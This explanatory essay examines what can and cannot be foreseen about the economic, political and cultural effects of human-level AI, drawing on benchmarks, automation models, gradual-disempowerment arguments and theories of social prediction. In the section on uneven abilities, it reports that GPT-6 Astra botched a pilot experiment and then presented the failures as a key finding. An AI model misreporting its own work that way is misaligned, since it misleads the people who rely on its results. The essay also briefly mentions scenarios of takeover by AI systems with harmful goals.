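# Social and Political Consequences of Human-Level AI: What Can Be Foreseen and What Cannot

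## What is being predicted, and from what starting point

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do most of the tasks people do, about as well as people do them. Forecasters have argued since the 1950s about when it will arrive. How it would affect society is a separate question, which includes its effects on wages, prices, how people feel about machines that can do their work, and how they vote. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call both the pace of technical progress and the effect of new technology on society unpredictable. They allow that AI could radically change work, politics and culture, or that it could be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

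Predictions about the social and political consequences of human-level AI are conditional on machines reaching human level. Nobody can check them without first defining "human level."

### What counts as human level

A machine performs at human level on a task when it does the task at least as well as a competent person paid to do it, at a comparable cost. Extending this definition to "most tasks" requires deciding which jobs count, how good a worker the machine must match, and how much it may cost.

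In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. A decade later, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) needed a definition that its panelists could attach a date to. LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Its definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is stricter about quality and cost but leaves out physical work.

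| | High-level machine intelligence | AGI in LEAP's 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics list | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | At least equal to the median paid worker | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Share of the work | The job as a whole | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks |
| Training allowed | Up to six months | No stated allowance |
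| Cost limit | 10,000 times the human cost | 5 times the human cost |

Machines could meet one of these definitions years before the other. In desk work, a system that did an accountant's job as well as the median accountant, at 1,000 times the cost, would count toward HLMI but be far too expensive for LEAP's AGI. The two cost limits differ by a factor of 2,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system's cost would take between five and six years to fall from the upper limit to the lower one. They also cite prices that fell about thirteenfold a year for a fixed score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests, which would shorten the wait to about three years. Physical work could instead delay HLMI, because the government's list of occupations includes roofers, nurses and cooks. HLMI therefore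 requires capable robots, which LEAP's AGI does not.

Muehlhauser suggested choosing the thresholds to fit the purpose. Someone interested in the job market might ask when machines, after a year of training, can replace median workers in 70% of occupations at the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might care only about a few fields, such as AI research and computer security, and would set the threshold at the 90th percentile of workers with no cost limit. Few forecasters define their target this precisely, so two experts who give different dates may have different machines in mind.

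An AI system's abilities improve at different rates, so it meets a threshold that covers nearly all jobs only once it can do the hardest of them. By then, as Muehlhauser pointed out, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others. Much of the social effect would therefore arrive one occupation at a time, before any system met the threshold.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

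GPT-5.5 scored very differently on two tests of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations. Most involve research and writing that would take a professional about a day, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment client. Expert graders choose between the AI's output and a professional's, or declare a tie. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed for clients, including 3D models, animated advertisements and floor plans. The median project was 11.5 hours of work for $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. GPT-5.5 succeeded 6.3% of the time. The best score on the test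 rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, in July 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; Import AI, 2026).

Stronger models have come out since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without specifying a percentile or a cost limit. It published no GDPval score for the new model (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...*). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models and puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, but it compares models only with one another, not with people. The research institute Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving models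 its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. In November, OpenAI advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including those two, met the employee standard.

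### Tasks, jobs and uneven abilities

Some of the gap between 84.9% and 6.3% arises because RLI leans heavily on images, video and 3D software, where models are weaker than they are with text. The rest arises because AI abilities are uneven. A person who is good at one kind of task is usually good at similar ones, so an employer can use a graduate's exam result to judge how they will do at work. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that this inference fails for AI, and "jagged" has become the usual word for the pattern. In RLI, the time a project takes a human does not predict whether a model will succeed at it. According to the Center for AI Safety, models still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

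Test tasks are also more self-contained than real jobs. In GDPval and RLI, the worker gets everything needed at the start and has no client to question or company policy to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, therefore expect that even if models score very highly, the profession will survive, with its members delegating work and checking it, as programmers already do. An older essay, Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, said that the tasks models had mastered by about 2023 were ones an employer could give a new hire in the first five minutes. That no longer holds, because models now handle day-long assignments, but they still make mistakes when a task requires judgment in context. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer.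 It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

Checking this kind of work also takes skill. For one RLI project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to reduce the need for human reviewers, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human reviewers passed.

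A model can do much of a task without replacing the person who does it. Hong and colleagues stress that work meeting 65% of the criteria has failed, because someone still has to find and repair every mistake, so the employee stays. Once a model does a task well enough, the task passes to the model. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step. A job consists of many tasks and may include a bottleneck task, one that machines cannot yet do and without which the rest of the work has little value. A job with a bottleneck task still needs a person, though Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to automate what remains to grow as machines take over more of the surrounding work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, places the current gaps mainly in taste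 and judgment, and adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

### From capability to consequence

Several steps separate a test score from a change in society. The first is capability, and the second is adoption, the spread of a capability into actual use. Adoption can lag far behind capability because firms have to learn that a tool works, trust it, rearrange their work around it and satisfy insurers and regulators. Adoption has practical effects on prices, output and jobs, and these effects shape what people feel, what they admire or resent, and what they ask of governments. The later steps do not follow automatically from the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects, neither of which could have been inferred from an automation rate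 of 15.8%.

Uncertainty builds up with each step. If a forecaster is 80% confident at each of four steps, given that the previous ones have happened, confidence in the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Confidence falls less when several routes could lead to the same outcome, and some outcomes skip steps. The Yale Review essay links chatbots' use of "I" to users who see them as companions, therapists or romantic partners, which can happen without any change in prices or employment. Similarly, a clerk may dread a machine that no employer has bought yet. Later steps can also affect earlier ones, since a law that requires a human signature, or customers who dislike dealing with software, will slow adoption.

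It is useful to separate two strands of AI's effects. The practical trajectory is how AI changes what gets done, by whom and at what price. The emotional and cultural trajectory is how people feel about AI and what it comes to mean to them, including attachment, fear, status, taste and belief. This is a working distinction to test against the evidence, with no established theory behind it. Politics doesn't fit neatly into either strand, since a person may vote because of a lost salary, a grievance or both. It is also uncertain whether the practical strand is the more predictable one, as many people would guess. About two thirds of LEAP's experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which is a fairly firm expectation about an emotional matter, whereas their forecasts for when AGI will arrive spread over decades.

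### Direction, size and timing

An outcome is foreseeable if someone can predict it better than a baseline forecast that takes no insight, such as "the trend continues" or "nothing changes". Such baselines can be hard to beat. Carie Mullins's 2012 review of past technology forecasts, which Muehlhauser cites, suggests that extrapolating measured trends has typically worked better than asking experts.

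A forecast can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of expert human effort, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed, so the panelists were right about the direction but more than seven months off on the timing. Genewein and colleagues instead make a less precise claim so that they can be more confident in it. They consider it highly plausible that the cognitive work today's AI can do will become a cheap commodity, even if their cost estimates are off by some orders of magnitude.

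An invented case shows the differences. A bookkeeper charges each client $400 a month, and her fee has risen 3% a year. Then software becomes available that costs $20 a month and matches her at the tasks that fill 80% of her hours. A competitor who uses it can undercut her, so a forecaster can say with some confidence that fees for routine bookkeeping will fall, but not by how much. If competition forces bookkeepers to pass on the whole saving, clients will pay $80 for the remaining human work and $20 for the software, or $100 in all. But the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, such as chasing missing receipts and answering for errors to the tax office, and she may be able to charge more for them. Clients may also keep paying $400 and ask for more advice.

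Timing matters just as much to the score. Suppose the fee a year later is $395 because most clients have not yet switched. The trend baseline, which ignored the software, predicted $412 and missed by $17. A forecaster who predicted $100 within the year had the direction right but missed by $295. For some practical outcomes, even the direction is unclear. Each client needs fewer of the bookkeeper's hours, but cheaper bookkeeping may bring in small businesses that had not used a bookkeeper before, so the number of bookkeepers could rise or fall.

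Her clients' feelings are harder to sum up in a number. Some will be relieved that no one sees their untidy accounts, and others will miss the person who noticed when they were in trouble. No one can say whether clients will be happier on average. It is safer to predict that those who have known her for twenty years will mind her absence more than those who only emailed her. This prediction covers only the direction of an emotional outcome, and a survey could check it.

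The baseline for her vote is that she votes as she did last time. A fall in income might draw her to a party that promises to protect her trade, one that offers retraining, or one that blames somebody else, or she might stay at home. Her choice depends partly on what the parties say about software and bookkeepers, which in this example they have not yet decided. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much income she had lost would have little reason to depart from the baseline.

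## What economic and political theory says should follow

When machines take over some of a job's tasks, economists can work out what happens to prices and then to hiring, which lets them explain why the number of bookkeepers, for example, might rise or fall. Political theory has no comparable model, but it does have an argument that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

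### Tasks, prices and jobs

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the task model that much research on automation uses. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, they show that automation always lowers labor's share of the income from production, because machines displace people from some tasks. Automation also makes production cheaper, so firms can sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. New tasks in which people have the advantage over machines create further work. Demand for labor can rise or fall, depending on the sizes of these effects.

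Automation's effect on employment depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. A hypothetical service consists entirely of labor, takes ten hours and sells for $100. Machines then take over nine of the ten hours at negligible cost, and competition drives the price down to $10. Each sale now supports one hour of work, so employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. Their response is measured by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% cut in price. If e is the same at every price, a tenfold price cut multiplies purchases by 10^e. Since each purchase requires a tenth as much labor as before, employment is multiplied by 10^(e−1).

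| Elasticity (e) | Purchases | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times the old level |

Even someone who knew years in advance which of an occupation's tasks machines would take over, and at what cost, would not know whether the occupation would shrink by two thirds or grow tenfold.

The formula assumes that customers receive the whole saving. If only a few firms own the software and they cut the price to $50, purchases double at e = 1 and quadruple at e = 2, but employment falls to 20% or 40% of its old level. Only an elasticity above 3.3 would keep employment from falling. Elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant over such a large price cut. A household that needs one tax return a year will not buy ten because the price has dropped, and for many professional services nobody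 has observed demand at a tenth of today's price.

### When no bottleneck task is left

The workers still have jobs because the remaining hour of human work is a bottleneck task. Suppose that machines keep improving until they can do that hour of work too, that their part of the service costs $1, and that e is 2.

| Human work left per sale | Price | Employment compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
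| 10% | $11 | 8.3 times |
| 1% | $2 | 25 times |
| 0.1% | $1.10 | 8.3 times |
| None | $1 | Zero |

Employment in the occupation grows 25-fold while machines take over 99% of the work, then falls to zero as they take over the last 1%. Just before the occupation vanished, a forecaster who extended the trend would predict more growth.

This example holds wages fixed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) lets them vary and finds a similar hump in wages across a whole economy. In its model, production requires many small tasks of differing difficulty, and a shortage of one makes the others less useful. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, which rises over time. At first, automation raises wages because plentiful machinery makes scarce human work more valuable. Later, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks that eventually cannot employ them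 all. The rest have to compete directly with machines and work for what it would cost to use a machine instead.

When this happens depends on how much capital the economy has. If K is capital and L is labor, measured in comparable units, labor stops being scarce once machines can do a share K/(K+L) of all tasks. One of Korinek and Suh's calculations uses ten units of capital to one of labor. By their formula, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do about 82% of tasks. Wages then fall back to their starting level by the time machines can do 10/11, or 91%, of tasks, even though the other 9% still require people.

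That calculation keeps capital fixed. In practice, high returns attract investment, and more machinery raises the value of the work that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that if automation is fast enough, wages can fall even if some work is never automated. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, two of which used dates from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was five to 20 years away.

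| Scenario | Difficulty of human tasks | Full automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit | Never | Rise throughout |
| Baseline AGI | Upper limit | After 20 years | Rise, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit | After 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many easy tasks and a long tail of hard ones | Never | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

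The outcome depends on whether human tasks have an upper limit of difficulty. Korinek and Suh think they might, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If machines pass that limit, new tasks do not protect workers in this model, because new jobs only recombine old mental operations. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, putting it into words, reading the result and judging it. People did all of these things before, and a machine that could do each of them could also do the new job.

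People could still choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and show that enough of them would keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible. The number of such jobs would depend on people's preferences and the law, so forecasting wages in this case requires predicting both.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo also uses the word "bottleneck", but for any work that growth requires, such as producing food or energy, whether or not machines can do it. This section calls it "essential work", which is clearer here. All other work, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics, is supplementary.

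In this model, the economy eventually automates all essential work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold up an ever-growing amount of compute. People may still do supplementary work, but they can't earn more than the cost of the compute that would do the same job. If that compute costs $20 an hour, an employer will replace a worker who asks for $25 and keep one who accepts $15.

Reducing the compute that work requires would not by itself push this ceiling toward zero. If every kind of work came to need half as much compute, a person's work would replace half as much of it, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the value of the output saved would stay the same. But total output keeps growing with compute while wages stay under their ceiling, so labor's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain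 and 10^54 for the compute that humanity might eventually have. Eight billion brains at the upper figure come to about 10^28.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If some workers withdrew to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to, total output could not rise in an efficient market. They must therefore already contribute, and earn, at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it. The proof requires labor and compute to be the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to compete for them with an economy full of machines.

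The apparent conflict between this result and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model comes mostly from different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, too, wages end up no lower than they would be without any automation. But that level can be far below the peak, and today's workers already benefit from a great deal of machinery.

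The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough automates tasks immediately, and wages in an occupation drop suddenly when its last task is automated. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, add that AI grows at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labor do not. Restrepo sets this difference aside by counting energy as part of compute and assuming that computers can control whatever machinery a job needs. If robots and factories lag far behind software, physical work could remain a bottleneck for years, and the people who do it might be paid more.

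The fall in labor's share of income is the firmest of these predictions, provided that machines can do everything. Until they can, pay could rise or fall.

### Why governments need their citizens

Restrepo's title refers to the idea that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in an AGI economy nobody would miss them. Strikes depend on workers being missed, and citizens have similar leverage over their governments.

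*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that hold works. Citizens influence the state openly, by voting and protesting. They also influence it without trying, because it needs their taxes, labor and service as soldiers and police. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it matters more than elections.

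Human-level AI would allow a state to get its revenue from AI companies and keep order with machines. The state would then have less to lose by neglecting its citizens and would find it easier to suppress them. Elections could continue, but politicians might depend on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law. People could become richer in absolute terms while losing political influence.

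The argument requires machines that do more than desk work. A state with AI that met only LEAP's definition of AGI could do without many of its taxpayers but would still need soldiers and police officers. The argument also assumes that governments treat citizens well because they need them, and that courts, habits and voting rights would not be enough to protect citizens once that need had gone.

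One remedy would be to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on government payments while the government would depend less on their taxes. Someone who loses a benefit or pension today may be able to go back to work, but they couldn't do so in an economy with no demand for human labor.

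Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would remove this limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply critical in other respects, accepts the point. These AI systems can also offer people unlimited patience and affection, which gives individuals a reason to adopt them whatever their effect on the wider culture.

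It is unclear how likely this is. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and argue that competition would push even reluctant firms and governments in this direction. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as unlikely but very damaging (a tail risk). Carvalho also considers a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom possible.

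### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government lives on income that depends little on its citizens' work, such as oil revenue. Many rentier states serve their people badly, a pattern known as the resource curse. In the 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain this pattern by incentives, since a government that gets its money from natural resources gains little from educating its people. They compare AGI with oil because both require a great deal of capital, tend to end up under the control of a few, and bring in money without the help of most of the population.

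They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI does not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still has to pay. Their argument also weakens the case for nostalgic jobs, because even if parents always prefer a human teacher, someone has to be willing to fund the school.

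Oil states differ too much to support a firm prediction. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had an autocrat who came to power in the 1970s and stayed for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear for their power. Drago and Laine object that a ruler who makes concessions can later return to repression, and that surveillance and cheap drones would leave rulers much less to fear.

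Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. On this evidence, established democracies would be safer than the oil analogy suggests. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and it needs its people to run the hospitals, the army and the oil industry itself. No oil state has been able to manage without nearly all of its people, so the evidence doesn't cover that case.

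The phrase "resource curse" also covers several different claims. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) finds that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing. This is only weak evidence about democracy, since a country could keep its factories while its citizens lost control of the government.

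### Votes, owners and resistance

Voting rights give people power that does not depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet governments protect their pensions, partly because they vote. Drago and Laine themselves list votes separately from economic usefulness as a reason governments care about people. The dispute is over whether voting rights would last if almost nobody were economically useful. The example of pensioners cannot settle this, because they live among workers whom the state still needs.

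Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep the vote but lose the influence it gives them. Something similar happened to the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. The monarchy lost its power visibly, however. Charles I lost a civil war and was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

Other critics accept that most people could lose power but expect somebody to end up with it. One critic, replying to *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, thinks a takeover by a small group of people, or by AI systems with harmful goals, is more likely than humanity as a whole losing influence. People who own shares in AI companies could live on the profits and hire AI advisers to protect their interests. That would not help anyone who owns nothing, and even the owners would depend on a state willing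 to enforce their property rights. Simon Lermen, replying to *The Intelligence Curse* on the same forum, doubts the standard account of the resource curse and argues that AI able to run an entire economy would already be dangerous in more direct ways.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticizes these scenarios because hardly anyone in them fights back. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organize, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička replies that they describe feedback that speeds up the loss of power but none that slows it down. People also act on what they expect. Just as depositors who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, the expectation of human-level AI could set off a major social conflict before the AI arrives. Jedlička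 calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

The objection is a reason to think a quiet, steady slide is less likely, but it leaves open what would happen instead. A conflict over AI could end in strict limits on its use, or a government could use AI to win.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this would happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. Laboratories develop new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organizations learn to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in methods does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

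Electricity made little difference to measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories benefited once their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This gave away the answer during testing but didn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed yet.

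Electricity is an imperfect comparison for human-level AI. Unlike electricity, a machine that matched people at most tasks could do much of the work of fitting itself into a firm, such as redesigning a factory or retraining its staff. Such a machine still could not speed up everything, because drug trials and experiments with economic policy take time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI. They argue that once machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks machines cannot yet do, including some that do not exist today. Human labor would therefore still be needed even if machines one day did everything people do now. Korinek and Suh's model contradicts this because, in it, new jobs are only new combinations of old tasks. The central disagreement is whether AI could also supervise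 AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm with strict human oversight would lose business to less careful competitors, although a law binding all firms equally would remove that pressure.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor look no further ahead than a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 but not superintelligent. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

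In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that by "normal" they do not mean that the effects of AI will be mild or easy to foresee, though many readers took it that way. Cars and social media had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because the effects came from how people used it. The spread of AI companions and reports of "AI psychosis", delusions linked to heavy chatbot use, surprised most observers. The election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialized by the time they wrote. They call the social impact of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if its capabilities stopped improving.

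Their own theory helps to explain why. Individuals, companies and governments can intervene at every step between a new capability and its effect on society, and a forecaster would have to guess each decision. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice and respond to an effect, but does not reveal in advance what that effect will be.

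## Why some social outcomes resist prediction

Forecasters struggled to predict people's decisions long before anyone asked about AI. Several twentieth-century writers argued that some social changes would be hard to predict even with better data. Others counter that strong competition leaves people so few options that the outcome is predictable whatever they would prefer.

### Ignorance, error and values

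The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic list of reasons in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People rarely know everything that an action will lead to, and finding out takes time they need for other things. They make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want one result so badly that they ignore the others, or act out of duty without considering the consequences. To illustrate duty, Merton used an example from Max Weber, the Protestants who believed their faith required them to work hard and spend little. They grew rich from their savings, and their wealth then made them less austere.

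These reasons explain why people fail to foresee the results of their own actions, but a well-informed observer might do better. An employer who replaces trainees with software to save money this year may not ask where experienced staff will come from in ten years, though an economist can. Merton's remaining reason, that publishing a prediction can change what people do, applies to observers as well.

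### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. But Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer encouraged workers to organize, and their unions slowed the process he had described. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a financial example in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). If investors believed a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall, they would sell on the third day and bring the fall forward.

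A forecast can also help to make itself true. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to build it before their rivals do. If they are right, the belief that advanced AI is inevitable causes some of the competition that makes it appear inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had already included this pressure in a 1993 forecast, arguing that people would stop at nothing to be first to create superintelligent machines.

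Forecasters can sometimes allow for these reactions. Suppose that 30% of a country's translators would leave the profession next year if nobody published a forecast, and that for each percentage point in a published forecast, the government spends enough on support to keep 0.5% of translators in work. If the published forecast were 30%, only 15% would leave. A forecast of 20% would be correct, because 30 − 20/2 = 20. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecast that remains correct after publication exists as long as a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome.

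The proof does not cover sudden reactions. Suppose instead that the government will ban machine translation of official documents if the forecast is above 25%, and do nothing otherwise. The ban would reduce the share of translators who leave from 30% to 5%. Any forecast above 25% is therefore too high, and any other is too low, so no published number can be right. Even where an accurate forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people will react, which may be as hard to predict as the original outcome.

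### What nobody can know yet

Popper's best-known argument is that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. Popper applied this to machines too, arguing that a calculating machine cannot predict its own future results because it gets them only by doing the calculation.

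Popper thought this argument still allowed some social prediction. Economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and a forecast of what follows *if* machines reach human level has this form. The argument also applies less to whether a discovery will happen than to what it will contain. An engineer may reasonably expect faster computer chips in five years without being able to design one.

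The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, it is easier to foresee what people will be able to do than what they will choose to do, which depends on laws, culture, chance and the order in which inventions arrive. The conjecture gives no dates, and it would be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it.

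Human-level AI would strengthen Popper's argument, because the machines could do research. A conditional forecast can assume that this AI exists, but not what it will discover. That matters little for a forecast of bookkeeping fees one year later, but a great deal for a forecast of how people will live after twenty years of machine-driven research.

### Early ignorance and late control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy has adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British Royal Commission in the early days of the car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Suburbs that depended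 on cars did not exist yet, so the commission could not have observed them.

The dilemma does not always hold. Governments eventually removed lead from gasoline even though refiners and carmakers had relied on it for decades. It also applies more to some effects than to others. Early drivers could see that a car was faster than a horse, but the car's effects on where people lived came from millions of later decisions. Collingridge concluded that governments should spend less effort on forecasting and favor technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. A technology's effects become easier to predict as the technology becomes harder to change, so the best forecasts tend to come when people can do the least with them.

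### An experiment with parallel histories

History happens only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would have been a hit if a few early listeners had chosen differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem by running the same artificial music market eight times.

Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and download it for free. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. To make sure the music was unfamiliar, Salganik and colleagues excluded bands that had toured widely, then showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognized any of the bands or songs.

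They ran two experiments, each with about 7,200 people. About 1,400 participants in each saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top.

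Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads. They measured its quality by its share in the independent group, which saw no download counts. Quality therefore meant how much this audience liked the song when nobody could copy anyone. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between all pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even without copying, so they also split the independent group randomly in half 1,000 times and compared the halves.

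Visible download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so in all eight worlds of each experiment. They also made it harder to predict which songs would be popular. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between halves of the independent group, and the differences were larger in the second experiment, where the ranking was more prominent. In the *New York Times Magazine* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song ranked in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing among the five most successful.

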